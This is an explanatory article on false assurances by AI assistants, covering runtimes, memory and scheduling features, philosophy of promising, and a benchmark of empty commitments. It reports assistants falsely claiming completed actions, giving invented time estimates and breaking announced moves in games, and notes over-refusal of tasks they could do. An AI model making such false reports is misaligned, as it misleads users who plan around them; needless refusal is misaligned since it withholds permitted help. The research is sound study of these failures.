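# False assurances by AI assistants: misplaced trust, wasted time and promises that are not kept

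## What an assistant can carry beyond a single reply

An AI assistant is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. People use them to draft letters, look things up and organise work. In doing so, they often receive assurances, which are statements that invite the user to count on something, such as that a report will be ready in the morning, that a preference will carry over to the next conversation, or that a complaint has gone to the right department. Some of these assurances are false because nothing in the system will make the promised thing happen. Whether an assurance is false depends less on its wording than on the software around the assistant.

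TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this* describes how the technology site's AI editor asked ChatGPT to turn nine photographs of printed tables into a spreadsheet. The tables had roughly 250 entries on the first registered Brazilian jiu-jitsu black belts in the UK. ChatGPT replied that it would transcribe them and that its next message would contain a download link. An hour later he asked how much longer it would take, and ChatGPT said two to three hours. The next day there was still no file. When he asked again, ChatGPT replied that it could not keep working once a message turn ends, and that everything it does has to happen "inside an active reply window".

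That explanation is roughly right, although a model's description of its own workings is weak evidence about them. ChatGPT was wrong to add that the editor's question about timing had "paused the build". The reply in which it promised the spreadsheet had ended an hour before he asked, and no process was running.

### How a turn begins and ends

A chat assistant is built around a language model, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that the developer sets during training. The weights stay fixed while people use the product, even when a user corrects a mistake or mentions a birthday.

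The software around the model, called the runtime, controls when the model runs, what tools it has and what it can store. When the user sends a message, the runtime combines the system prompt (instructions from the developer or operator that the model reads before the user's messages), the conversation so far and the new message into one text. This text must fit into the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account when it writes a reply. The model computes a likely next fragment of a word from the text, the runtime appends it, and these steps repeat until the model produces a marker that ends the reply. The runtime then stops calling the model.

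An ordinary chat model does no computing for the user between messages. When the user writes again, the runtime resends the whole conversation, including the model's promise of a spreadsheet, and the model continues that text. There was no job whose progress the model could check, so "About 2–3 hours" was most likely just a plausible continuation of a conversation in which somebody had promised a spreadsheet. In a very long conversation, the runtime may also have to drop or condense the oldest parts, so even a preference stated earlier in the same chat can be lost.

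Tools let an assistant do more before its reply ends. The developer gives the model a list of functions, such as a web search or a calendar, and the model can write a structured request for one of them instead of prose. The runtime carries out the request and adds the result to the context, and the model continues. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of promises that assistants cannot keep, therefore defines a turn as everything the assistant does between a user message and handing control back, including tool calls. A turn can last two seconds or, in products built for long jobs, several hours. Writing "Let me check that" is harmless if the assistant then runs a search in the same turn.

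Tang and colleagues list four properties that decide whether an assistant can keep a promise about what happens after the turn: whether it can act after the turn, whether it can schedule actions or set event triggers, whether it keeps memory across sessions, and whether it can create obligations for other people. All four depend on the deployment, so the same model may be able to keep a promise in one app but not in another. Developers give the model descriptions of its tools, as the study notes, but almost never tell it whether it will run again.

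### What can outlast the reply

The simplest thing an assistant can carry beyond a conversation is a note. With saved memory, the runtime stores a short text in a database and adds it to the context of later conversations, without changing the model's weights. Remembering therefore takes two steps, writing the note and retrieving it, and products have handled them differently. In September 2025, the programmer and blogger Willison found that Claude began every conversation blank and recalled earlier ones only through two search tools. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* described a different design, in which Claude writes separate topics into memory during the chat and paying users can also search old conversations. An older version, which some Enterprise customers still use, summarizes past chats every 24 hours.

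ChatGPT draws on saved memories and on a looser record of past chats. That record does not keep every detail, and in *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* OpenAI advises people to use saved memories for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind. Temporary chats in ChatGPT and incognito chats in Claude add nothing to memory. Claude also leaves out sensitive subjects such as health unless the user opts in, and Anthropic excludes some information, such as immigration status, even when the user asks Claude to remember it. If an allergy counts as health information, Claude might therefore promise to remember a shellfish allergy but not save it under the default settings, although it is supposed to show a notice the first time it declines to save something of this kind.

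Project files last longer than a chat too. A project is a folder whose documents the runtime can supply to each conversation inside it. But a scheduled task created inside a project cannot read the files stored there, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. An assistant that promised "Every Monday I'll check the figures you uploaded" could not keep that promise through such a task. A user would be unlikely to guess this, since the figures and the scheduler both exist.

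A scheduled task is a stored instruction with a time or event attached. When the time comes or the event occurs, the runtime starts the model again without waiting for a message. Anthropic explains in *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* that each run in Claude is a new session that works from the saved instructions. A detail from the original conversation may therefore not affect the run if it was never saved in the instructions or the memory.

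When an assistant files a ticket, it writes a record into a company's support system, and a member of staff has to pick it up. An assistant cannot by itself commit somebody else to a phone call, which is why Tang and colleagues treat "A colleague will call you back" as empty wherever the assistant has no way to delegate. A ticket at least puts a request on file for staff to act on.

The last possibility is an agent session, a long turn on a remote computer that continues while the user is away. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's product for delegating whole tasks, can run this way. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, such a session continues after the user closes their computer but loses access to the files on it, and any working files that Claude does not deliver to the user are lost when the session ends.

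The table matches common promises with these functions. It follows the scheme of Tang and colleagues, with a last row for the spreadsheet.

| Promise | Function it needs | What the assistant has to do before the reply ends |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll remind you tomorrow" | A scheduler and a way to notify the user | Create the reminder |
| "I'll tell you when it changes" | A monitor or event trigger | Set up the monitor |
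| "I'll remember that next time" | Memory across sessions | Save the memory |
| "I'll email it to you" | An email tool, plus a scheduler if it is for later | Send it, or schedule a task that can |
| "Someone will call you" | A link to human staff | Open a ticket or escalate the case |
| "It will be ready tomorrow" | An agent session or a scheduled task | Start the session or create the task |

The right-hand column matters as much as the middle one, because an assistant with a working scheduler can still write "I'll remind you" without using it.

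### When the assistants gained these functions

The first such feature was memory, which OpenAI began testing in ChatGPT with a small portion of users on 13 February 2024 and opened to free and paying users on 5 September, according to the dated updates in its *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024). On 10 April 2025 ChatGPT began to draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations, and free users received a lighter version from 3 June. The Decoder, an AI news site, wrote that OpenAI had not clearly explained how the April version differed from the earlier memory. Anthropic followed in September 2025 with *Bringing memory to teams at work*, which introduced memory in Claude, at first for Team and Enterprise customers. By August 2026 memory was on by default for Claude's free and individual paid plans but off for people on Team and Enterprise plans until they turned it on, according to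 Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

OpenAI introduced Tasks, a scheduling feature for ChatGPT, to Plus, Pro and Team subscribers in January 2025 (Fortune, 2025). Google announced an equivalent for paying Gemini users on 6 June 2025 in *Plan ahead with scheduled actions in the Gemini app* (Citron, 2025). 9to5Google reported a limit of ten active actions. Free ChatGPT accounts gained access to scheduling in August 2026, according to *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool* (Bonifacic, 2026).

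Work that continues while the user is away has the most complicated history. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent for paying users in July 2025 and has since retired it. Its successor, ChatGPT Work, dates from 9 July 2026 and can work on a project for hours, according to Quick Online Tips' *How to Use ChatGPT Agent (Now ChatGPT Work)* (2026). On 29 September OpenAI announced "dots", agents with their own cloud computer. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、24時間働くAI担当者「dots」リリースへ* (2026) told Japanese readers that, unlike ordinary ChatGPT, a dot continues when the user leaves. By December dots had reached Plus subscribers worldwide, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

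At the end of 2026, all three companies sell some form of background work, on quite different terms. OpenAI allows three active scheduled tasks on a free account, five on Plus and fifteen on Pro. Free tasks run at most once a day, in a loose window such as "morning". Claude schedules tasks only on paid plans. Google's agent, Gemini Spark, can run up to 15 tasks at a time and keeps working in a remote browser after the user closes the device. In October 2026, Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* still described the agent as experimental and unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria.

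### True in one mode, false in another

"An assistant cannot work in the background" used to be sound general advice. Members of OpenAI's user forum gave it to somebody who had waited more than four days for a picture, in the thread *Feedback & Suggestions Regarding Long Render Delays in Image Generation*, though one of them noted exceptions for deep research (a mode that compiles long reports) and scheduled events. ChatGPT's agent mode could also have worked while the TechRadar editor was away, but he thought agents unreliable at reading dense tables. As of late 2026, a dot in the ChatGPT app can work in the background, though an ordinary conversation there still cannot.

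A ChatGPT Plus subscriber who types "remind me at nine" can get a real reminder, but not if she says it in a voice chat, because OpenAI does not support scheduled tasks there or in GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build. Even a task that has been scheduled may fail to run. ChatGPT can pause a task if the user archives or deletes its chat, or if the task is waiting for an approval. Scheduled tasks in Anthropic's Claude run while the computer is asleep, unless the user has picked a local folder for the work, in which case the computer must be awake and the app open. Google warns in *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* that a schedule will not run once the user has reached a usage limit, and it advises against relying on monitors for anything urgent, such as tickets going on sale.

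It is hard to establish how many users know which case applies to them, and the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In June 2026, seventeen months after the launch of Tasks, an Engadget reporter covering a new page for managing them admitted that he had only just learned ChatGPT could schedule prompts (Bonifacic (2026), *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks*). Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Two Claudes for One!*, counted the line between chatting with Claude and giving it work among Anthropic's "more confusing distinctions". Casual users are unlikely to be better informed than these writers, who follow the products for a living.

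Anthropic has been removing the line between a conversation the user steers and a job the user delegates. In the spring of 2026, its tutorial *Choosing between Claude Cowork or Chat* still taught users to tell the two apart. In September the company began merging Chat and Cowork on its Pro and Max plans, announced in *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*, and in October the merged version became generally available to Enterprise customers. Its message box no longer offers a choice between them. Claude will probably make fewer promises in a mode that cannot keep them, since any conversation can now turn into a task. But users also lose a label that told them what to expect, and until the rollout is complete, two people with the same app may not have the same features. OpenAI's users still choose Chat or Work before they type.

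A user can check whether a promised task exists outside the reply. After creating a task, ChatGPT displays a confirmation with its name. Claude proposes a schedule that takes effect only when the user clicks a button. Both list their tasks on a page called Scheduled. The editor with the nine photographs had only the assistant's statement in the chat.

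## What counts as a false assurance

ChatGPT gave the TechRadar editor more than one kind of assurance. It promised to transcribe the tables, which committed it to doing something. Its estimate of two to three hours was a prediction. An assistant can also claim an ability ("I can read tables from photographs") or report a completed action ("I've saved the file"). A user can rely on any of these. A prediction is false if the event does not happen, a claim of ability if the assistant cannot do the thing, and a report if the action was not done. A promise is harder to assess because it does not describe anything that could be true or false when the speaker makes it.

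The wording alone often doesn't show which kind of assurance is meant. "It will be ready tomorrow" could be a promise to do the work or a prediction about work already under way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which could be a forecast or an order depending on who says it to whom.

### Searle's conditions for a promise

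The standard account of promising comes from the American philosopher John Searle, whose *What is a Speech Act?* (1965) gives nine conditions for a sincere promise without defects. Speaker and hearer must understand each other, and the speaker must not be joking, acting in a play or talking under threat. The sentence must express a proposition, which must be about a future act of the speaker's own. The hearer must prefer that the act be done, and the speaker must believe this. It must not be obvious to both of them that the speaker would do it anyway. The speaker must intend to do it and intend the words to create an obligation to do it. The speaker must also intend the hearer to recognise these intentions from the conventional meaning of the sentence, and the rules of the language must make it a sentence for promising.

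A promise must be about the speaker's own future act, which excludes some assurances that sound like promises. A speaker can't promise a past act, so "Reminder set" is a report, however firmly the assistant says it. A speaker also can't promise that another person will act, although Searle allows a promise to see to it that they do.

The list does not require the speaker to be able to perform the act. Searle thought that anyone who intends to do something must believe it possible, so he saw no need for an extra condition. A sincere speaker therefore only has to believe that the act is possible, and may be wrong. Tang and colleagues cite Searle for the stricter rule that a promise presupposes a speaker who can perform the act. This rule suits assistants better because anyone with access to an assistant's configuration can check which tools it has, while its beliefs, if it has any, are very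 hard to establish.

A promise that is impossible to keep may still count as a promise. In his later book chapter *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969), Searle allows that a speech act can still take place when it violates one of its conditions. He also counts insincere promises as promises, because a speaker who says "I promise" takes responsibility for intending to do the act, even if they don't intend to do it.

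### Empty, unanchored and falsely reported

Research on software agents has long treated a commitment as a relation between two parties, and Tang and colleagues build on that work. They write a commitment as

c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

In a commitment, a debtor owes a creditor an action once a condition holds, within a certain time, unless something releases the debtor. Suppose a user writes "Remind me at nine tomorrow" and the assistant agrees. The assistant, as debtor, then owes the user a reminder once the clock reaches nine, soon enough to still be of use, unless, for example, the user calls it off.

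Such a commitment is feasible if the assistant can take some sequence of actions that would carry out action α when condition φ holds and within time δ. Otherwise, it is empty. The test depends on the assistant's tools and runtime, so it doesn't require judging what the model believes or intends, or waiting until the promised time.

Tang and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a commitment can be empty:

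- In a capability failure, nothing in the deployment performs the action at all, as when an assistant without an email tool writes "I'll email you the summary".
- In a temporal failure, the action falls due when the assistant is not running and nothing can start it. "I'll remind you tomorrow" fails in this way if there is no scheduler.
- In an agentive failure, another person has to act and the assistant has no means of delegating, as with the promised callback from a colleague.

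A promise can fail in more than one way. If an assistant without tools says "I'll email you the summary tomorrow", the promise fails on capability, because it can't send email, and on time, because it can't act later on its own. Tang and colleagues record both failures but classify the promise as a capability failure. That fits, because the assistant still couldn't send the email if the operator added only a scheduler.

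Tang and colleagues count "A colleague will call you back" as a commitment, of the agentive type. For Searle, it could only be a prediction or a promise to arrange the call. Tang and colleagues' view seems right for customer service, where the assistant speaks for a company and the customer stays near the phone.

A promise is feasible if the right tool exists. Tang and colleagues call a feasible promise anchored if the assistant calls an enabling tool in the same turn, and unanchored otherwise. The user gets no reminder from either an empty or an unanchored promise, but to fix the first the operator has to provide a tool, while to fix the second the model has to use the tool it has. The study checks only that a suitable call is present, so a promise would count as anchored even if the reminder were set for the wrong day.

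An assistant can also make a false action claim, such as writing "Done! Reminder set for 9 am" when no tool call in that turn has set one. A false action claim concerns a single turn, while the similar overclaim is a final report of work that the assistant's own record shows it did not do. The difference between a promise and a claim can be small. Tang and colleagues class "I've noted your request and will pass it on" as a promise and "I've passed your request on to the team" as a claim. A customer might well take them to mean the same thing, and either could stop her from contacting the company herself.

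### One request, four replies

The table shows how these definitions apply to four replies to "Remind me at nine tomorrow" in two deployments, one without a scheduler and one with a scheduler that can also create reminders.

| Reply | No scheduler | Scheduler available |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll remind you at nine tomorrow." | Empty commitment (temporal failure) | Unanchored promise; anchored if the assistant creates the reminder in the same turn |
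| "Done, your reminder is set for nine." | False action claim | False action claim; anchored if the assistant created the reminder in the same turn |
| "I can't send reminders. You could set an alarm on your phone." | Honest deferral | Over-refusal |
| "Do you mean nine in the morning?" | Clarifying question | Clarifying question |

The alarm advice is honest in one deployment but wrong in the other, where the assistant denies an ability it has. An over-refusal like this is not a false assurance, because it doesn't invite anyone to rely on the assistant, but the user misses a reminder she could have had. Tang and colleagues always report over-refusals alongside failures, because an assistant that declined every request would make no empty commitments.

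The scheme is weakest on clarifying questions, which Tang and colleagues put in a residual category, counted as neither failures nor successes. But a clarifying question from an assistant without a scheduler is misleading, since people seldom ask for the details of a job they cannot do. In the deployment without tools, 22.9% of the replies from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, fell into this category, and most of those only asked the user something. Some of these users would presumably have received an empty promise in the next message, but the study covers only single turns, so it does not show how many.

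People can apply the definitions consistently. Two annotators separately labelled the same 100 replies and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. The study's automatic checker reached only 0.70 against the human labels. It typically erred by classifying a reply as empty when the annotators had labelled it a deferral or a question.

### Harder cases

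An assistant that says "Once you send the file, I'll review it" doesn't need a scheduler to keep that promise, because it runs again when the user writes. Tang and colleagues counted promises of this kind separately and found none of them empty. Such a promise could still be empty under their definition. If the assistant cannot open that type of file, no sequence of actions could produce the review. If the user sends the file in a new chat, the model may have no record of agreeing to review it.

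Other promises hold only for a while. A user asks for metric units, and the assistant replies, "From now on I'll use metric." The model will probably comply for the rest of the chat, but without saved memory the preference will not carry over to a new one. Whether the promise was empty depends on the time window, δ, which "from now on" does not specify. If the window ends with the chat, the promise is feasible. If it includes later chats, an assistant without memory has made an empty commitment, and an assistant that has memory but did not save the preference has made an unanchored promise. Most people would probably take "from now on" to include later chats, so the assistant should add "in this chat" if that is all it can offer.

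A promise in a letter the assistant drafts for someone else is easier to classify. "I will follow up next week" in a cover letter is the applicant's promise, and it binds her once she sends the letter. Searle's exclusion of actors and jokers supports this reading, since the assistant is not speaking for itself. Software often fails to make this distinction. When Tang and colleagues ran their detector on chat logs from 2023 and 2024, human reviewers confirmed only 7 of 49 empty commitments it had flagged. Most of the rest were lines in stories, emails and role-play that users had asked for, or descriptions of what the assistant was about to do in the same reply.

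### Lies, hallucinations and other neighbours

A lie is a deliberate falsehood, so anyone who calls an assistant's promise a lie is making a claim about what goes on inside the model. The reply alone is not enough to establish that claim, because a promise can be empty without any intent to deceive.

The term "hallucination" comes closer. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, describe it as output that looks like an assertion but has no connection to the truth. That description fits a false action claim well, but it fits a promise less well, since a promise asserts nothing about the past or present that could be checked directly. Researchers also use the term "tool hallucination" for cases where a model tries to call a tool that does not exist. Tang and colleagues see the empty commitment as its counterpart in conversation, because the model calls no tool but its reply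 depends on an ability the assistant lacks.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for speech made without regard for whether it is true. Many writers apply the term to chatbots. Magnus and colleagues point out that it does not quite fit apologies, which can be sincere or insincere but not accurate or inaccurate. They consider widening the term to include indifference to whether a speech act succeeds. The wider sense would fit a model that writes "I'll remind you" whether or not it can set a reminder. It would fit less well for a model that declines when it has no scheduler and calls the tool when it has one. The models that Tang and colleagues studied varied a great deal in this respect.

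Sycophancy, the tendency to say what pleases the user at the expense of accuracy, may cause false assurances, but it is not the only possible cause. For example, ChatGPT falsely told the TechRadar editor that his question had "paused the build", which is unlikely to have pleased him.

A broken promise is one that the speaker could have kept but didn't, so finding one requires checking what happened afterwards. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on six games in which players announce a move and then choose one in private. In one game, everybody loses unless somebody volunteers for a task. Each game lasted a single round, so a player who broke its word faced no retaliation. On average, the models departed from the announced move in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29.4% for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

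These numbers are weak evidence about promises to users, because the researchers assigned the announcements and the prompts told the models to maximise their payout. Shi and colleagues think that models would probably break their own announcements too, but they did not test this. They call every departure from an announcement a lie. A second model scored the written reasoning behind the departures, and for most of the models tested, it rated the majority as showing little or no awareness of going back on an announcement. If a lie has to be deliberate, many of these departures may not be lies.

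### Whether a chatbot can promise or apologise

Some philosophers would deny that an AI assistant can make a promise. Magnus and colleagues make a similar argument about apologies. In one of their examples, a user opened a chat with Microsoft's Copilot by complaining that an earlier answer had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and wanted to "help make things right", although it had no information about the earlier question. Magnus and colleagues compare such replies to a recording that apologises to callers on hold for the delay.

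A serious apology includes a commitment not to repeat the wrong, so much of their case applies to promises too. Together with Searle's conditions, it gives the following argument:

1. To promise is to undertake an obligation, and to intend to meet it or at least take responsibility for having that intention.
2. An intention to act tomorrow has to last until tomorrow or leave something behind that guides the speaker then.
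3. A chatbot has no intentions, and often nothing of a conversation carries over to the next one.
4. Only somebody whom others can hold to account can undertake an obligation.
5. Nobody can hold a chatbot to account, because it cannot accept blame or resolve to do better.
6. A chatbot that writes "I promise" therefore makes no promise.

The claims about intention are easier to dispute. Magnus and colleagues doubt that language models have anything like beliefs, but acknowledge that other philosophers think they do. A scheduled task also functions partly like a lasting intention, since it outlives the conversation and triggers the action at the set time. Their remark that free versions of chatbots keep nothing between chats is no longer true of ChatGPT or Claude. Magnus and colleagues would reply that a chatbot that does better after an apology has still had no change of heart.

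The claims about accountability hold up better. A scheduler lets the assistant do what it said, but if the reminder fails, the user cannot meaningfully blame the scheduler or the model. Searle allows for insincere promises, but even an insincere speaker takes responsibility for intending to do what they promise. If a chatbot cannot be responsible for anything, it cannot make even an insincere promise.

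Perhaps users can pretend that a chatbot makes statements and promises without believing that it does. People use Orion's belt to find a patch of sky without believing that there is a hunter up there. Magnus and colleagues allow that a user can likewise treat chatbot output as somebody's statement and learn about the world from it. They see no such benefit in pretending that a chatbot apologises, at least while chatbots apologise whether or not they have made a mistake, because the pretence is only about the chatbot. A promise seems closer to a statement in this respect. If a chatbot says "I'll remind you at nine" and a working reminder is set, a user who treats the sentence as a promise will correctly expect her phone to remind her in the morning, but if there is no reminder, the same pretence leads her to oversleep.

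### Who owes the user something

The argument above would be a poor excuse for a company whose customer missed an appointment. Her loss is the same whether or not the chatbot's sentence was a promise in Searle's sense. In *Promising*, Scanlon (1998) notes that many philosophers trace the duty to keep promises to the rules of a social practice, while others, including Scanlon, think a broken promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations it disappoints.

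He bases it on a rule he calls Principle F, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes in full. Suppose A voluntarily and intentionally leads B to expect that A will do X. A knows that B wants this assurance, aims to give it and has good reason to think that it has succeeded. B knows all this, and A intends B to know it and knows that B does. Then A must do X, unless B consents to something else or there is a special justification.

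On Scanlon's account, a broken assurance can wrong a user who loses nothing by it. If she believes that a reminder will come and it doesn't, she has been wronged even if she wakes up in time without it. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson described a promise as an invitation to rely, which means to plan around the promised act. On accounts of that kind, a broken promise wrongs the user only if she loses something. Most complaints about assistants involve a loss, so the difference will seldom matter in practice.

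A chatbot does not satisfy Principle F any better than it satisfies Searle's conditions, since the principle requires the party giving the assurance to have knowledge and aims. A company can have both. When OpenAI sells a subscription with scheduled tasks, it intentionally leads subscribers to expect that the tasks will run, and it knows that they want to be sure of this. The company then has a duty to run them, whether or not the model itself can make a promise.

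The company's obligation is less clear when a model invents a promise that nobody at the company planned, such as a callback from a team that does not exist. The company did not aim to give that assurance, so Principle F does not apply. Scanlon has other principles for expectations that people create without promising. According to Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of course notes, these are less demanding, because they let the person who raised a false expectation correct it with a warning instead of fulfilling it. A company that knows its assistant makes empty commitments would then owe its users at least a warning, early enough for them to make other arrangements. When one firm trains the model and another deploys it, much of this duty plausibly falls on the deployer, because it chooses the tools and writes the system prompt. Magnus and colleagues add that designers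 should make clear to users who is responsible when a chatbot fails.

If the duty to keep a promise depends on the expectation it creates, someone whose promises are no longer believed seems to owe nothing, which few people would accept. Scanlon himself discusses such a case, a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that his friend no longer believes him. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, raises the related objection that Scanlon's account wrongly denies some people the ability to make binding promises, and proposes a modified version. For assistants, the unmodified account would mean that a company owes its users less the more often its product has failed them. A subscriber who no longer trusts the reminders but still pays for them would disagree, and she could appeal to the contract without any theory of promising.

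## Promises of work to be done later

Three things probably lead a model to promise later work. It learned to write from people, who can do work later, and helpful replies usually agree to the request. Developers also rarely tell the model what its runtime can do. Tang and colleagues tested this third explanation in an experiment. The first two are inferences from how developers train models and what the models write.

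### Why a model promises later work

A model learns most of its language in pretraining, by predicting the next piece of text in a very large collection. People wrote most of that text, and a person who writes "I'll get back to you tomorrow" will normally be there the next day to do it. A model trained on such exchanges will produce the same sentence, even though it stops running when its reply ends.

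Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a fuller version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*. On their account, pretraining teaches a model to imitate a large set of characters, many of them human, and later training selects and refines one of these, the Assistant. Because the Assistant draws on human characters, the model sometimes writes as if it had a body and a working day. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a blazer and a tie and would deliver products "in person", which it could not do. In the forum thread *Human behavior of misguide or cheating in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT told a user who wanted a drawing of a food kiosk that it typically needed "a few hours to a day", which is about what a human designer might say. These anecdotes fit the theory but do not test it, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour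 it explains.

In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) asked crowdworkers whether a machine could truthfully give the replies in about 100 short exchanges from each of nine sources, most of them collections used to train dialogue systems. The crowdworkers judged that a machine could not truthfully give about 30% of the replies in small talk between paid volunteers or about 20% of those on Reddit. They thought it could truthfully give almost every reply in a collection of conversations about restaurant bookings and similar errands.

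That last result is probably not reassuring about promises. The crowdworkers had to imagine either a futuristic robot or an advanced chatbot, and either could presumably book a table. "I'll book that for you" would therefore probably count as possible for a machine, even though it is an empty promise from a chatbot without a booking tool. The training text that looks safest by this measure may contain many such promises.

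After pretraining a model, developers usually train it further on people's judgments of its replies. When a user writes "Remember that I'm allergic to shellfish", "I'll remember" sounds more helpful than an explanation of how memory works. A person who rates the reply immediately cannot see whether the assistant remembers the allergy a week later, so an empty promise may score as well as a real one. The blog post *When Machines Make Promises They Don't Mean* quotes Anthropic as saying that sycophancy is general in models trained this way, and that people's preference for sycophantic answers probably contributes to it. But the quotation is about sycophancy in general, and nobody seems to have measured whether raters prefer empty promises to honest refusals.

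The remaining explanation, that the model lacks information about its own deployment, does not always hold. *GPT-5 Thinking*, an unofficial web page, reproduces what it presents as ChatGPT's system prompt from August 2025. The prompt describes the model as "incapable of performing work asynchronously" and forbids it to ask the user to wait or to estimate how long future work will take. OpenAI has not confirmed the text. If it is genuine, the company had presumably seen enough of these promises to write a rule against them.

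To test this explanation, Tang and colleagues ran each of their deployments twice. In one version the model read nothing about its runtime, and in the other it read a short factual paragraph, which for a deployment without tools began "You run only when the user sends a message." In that deployment the share of failed replies fell from 45.9% to 25.0%, and it fell for all four models in the main experiment. Missing information therefore causes a good part of the failures. But a quarter of the replies still failed, from models that had just read that they could not act later, so it cannot be the only cause. Human text and the habit of agreement are the obvious candidates for the rest. (The paragraph is also one of three fixes that the study compared.)

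### How the benchmark works

The 45.9% comes from a benchmark of 293 requests for something to happen after the reply: 93 for reminders and 50 each for monitoring, callbacks, later delivery and remembering something for the next conversation. A sentence or two of context precedes each request. For example, "I'm working through my bills tonight" might come before a request for a reminder to pay the rent.

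Tang and colleagues first looked for such requests in two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, and found none that passed their review. They then took 114 requests from a collection of commands to voice assistants and 26 from a collection of customer-support messages, and wrote the other 153 from templates.

They tested each request in five setups:

- The first is a plain chat assistant without tools.
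- The second adds a clock, a calculator and a document search, none of which lets the assistant do anything later.
- The third has these basic tools and a scheduler that can create tasks and reminders.
- The fourth has the basic tools and a memory that lasts across conversations.
- The fifth has the basic tools and a way to open tickets or pass a case to human staff.

No setup has all the functions, which makes it possible to see what each one does. No setup can send email, so a promise to email something cannot be kept in any of them. The tools are simulations that return fixed results.

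The system prompt also gave the assistant one of two roles, either "a helpful assistant" or a support agent for an invented electricity and gas company. Five setups, two roles and the presence or absence of the factual paragraph make 20 conditions. Four models answered every request once in every condition, giving 23,440 replies. The models were Google's Gemma 4 12B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B and Mistral's Ministral 3 14B. All four are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them, and small by current standards, with between 8 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

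Another model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, did most of the labelling. It first extracted every promise of later action from each reply, without seeing which tools the assistant had. Fixed rules then compared each promise with the setup and the tool calls. In a further step, GPT-6.1 Sol checked the reply for false action claims, refusals and questions. A reply counted as a failure if it contained a false action claim, an empty commitment or an unanchored promise. If it contained more than one of these, it was given the label that comes first in that list.

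### Results without tools

In the main condition, a general assistant with no tools and no information about its runtime, 37.2% of replies contained an empty commitment and another 8.7% made a false action claim, such as "Done! I've set a reminder". Together these made up 45.9% of replies (95% confidence interval 41.7% to 50.1%). In another 41.2%, the model openly declined or told users how to get the result themselves. The models were therefore able to decline such requests, but did so only some of the time.

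Qwen failed in 35.5% of replies, Gemma in 38.2%, Llama in 50.2% and Ministral in 59.7%. Size does not explain this order, since Ministral is the largest of the four.

The type of request affected the failure rate more than the model did. The table gives the failure rate for each type, averaged over the four models and both roles, when the models had no information about their runtime.

| What the user asks for | Requests | Failed without tools | Failed with a scheduler |
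|---|---|---|---|
| To remember something for next time | 50 | 82% | 62% |
| To send something later | 50 | 47% | 4% |
| A reminder | 93 | 28% | 3% |
| A callback from a person | 50 | 24% | 14% |
| To watch for an event | 50 | 19% | 6% |

Replies to memory requests failed 82.0% of the time, and replies to monitoring requests 18.8%. A general habit of agreeing cannot explain so wide a gap, because yes is the agreeable answer to all of these requests. Tang and colleagues think that the models have learned to decline some kinds of request. When a user asks for a reminder, a model often replies that it cannot set alarms and explains how to set one on a phone. There is no equally familiar reply to a user who mentions an allergy for next time. Saying "I'll remember" also causes the model no problem in the current chat, where it is true for a while.

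Reminders also differ in that only 18.4% of the replies contained a promise, yet 28% failed. In a setup without tools, a reply that fails without a promise must contain a false action claim, so about one reply in ten reported the job as done. Voice assistants on phones confirm reminders this way, and the models may have picked up the wording from them.

### What a scheduler, a memory or tickets change

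The general assistant's failure rate dropped from 45.9% to 32.8% when the models had a clock, calculator and document search, although these tools should make no difference to promises and Tang and colleagues write that they "barely help". Llama's rate fell from 50.2% to 19.5% and Ministral's from 59.7% to 33.8%, but Gemma's rose from 38.2% to 47.4% as its false action claims more than doubled. More than half of Llama's replies in this setup neither failed nor declined, and many of them were probably questions to the user. Every setup with a scheduler, memory or tickets also includes the basic tools, so the effect of those additions should be measured against the 32.8% rate.

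The failure rate fell from that baseline to 14.8% with the scheduler, 23.7% with tickets and 28.8% with memory. The scheduler had an advantage because it can serve reminders, monitoring and later delivery, which make up 193 of the 293 requests, while memory and tickets can each fully serve only 50.

Each tool addressed one kind of empty promise and left the others. With a scheduler, promises that failed only because the assistant would not be running almost disappeared, but 32.1% of the assistant's promises were still empty because it lacked the ability altogether, as when it offered to email or remember something. With memory, most promises to remember became feasible, but promises to act tomorrow stayed empty. An operator who adds one function therefore fixes one type of empty promise, and customers will still hear the others.

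Models did not always use the tools they had, and called an available scheduler in 54.8% of replies. Tang and colleagues first counted 16.4% of the promises that needed a tool call as unanchored, meaning made without one, but in more than half of these cases the model had mainly asked for a missing detail, such as the time of the reminder. Excluding those cases left 7.6% in which the model promised a reminder and never created it. The corresponding figures were 8.6% for memory and 2.3% for tickets.

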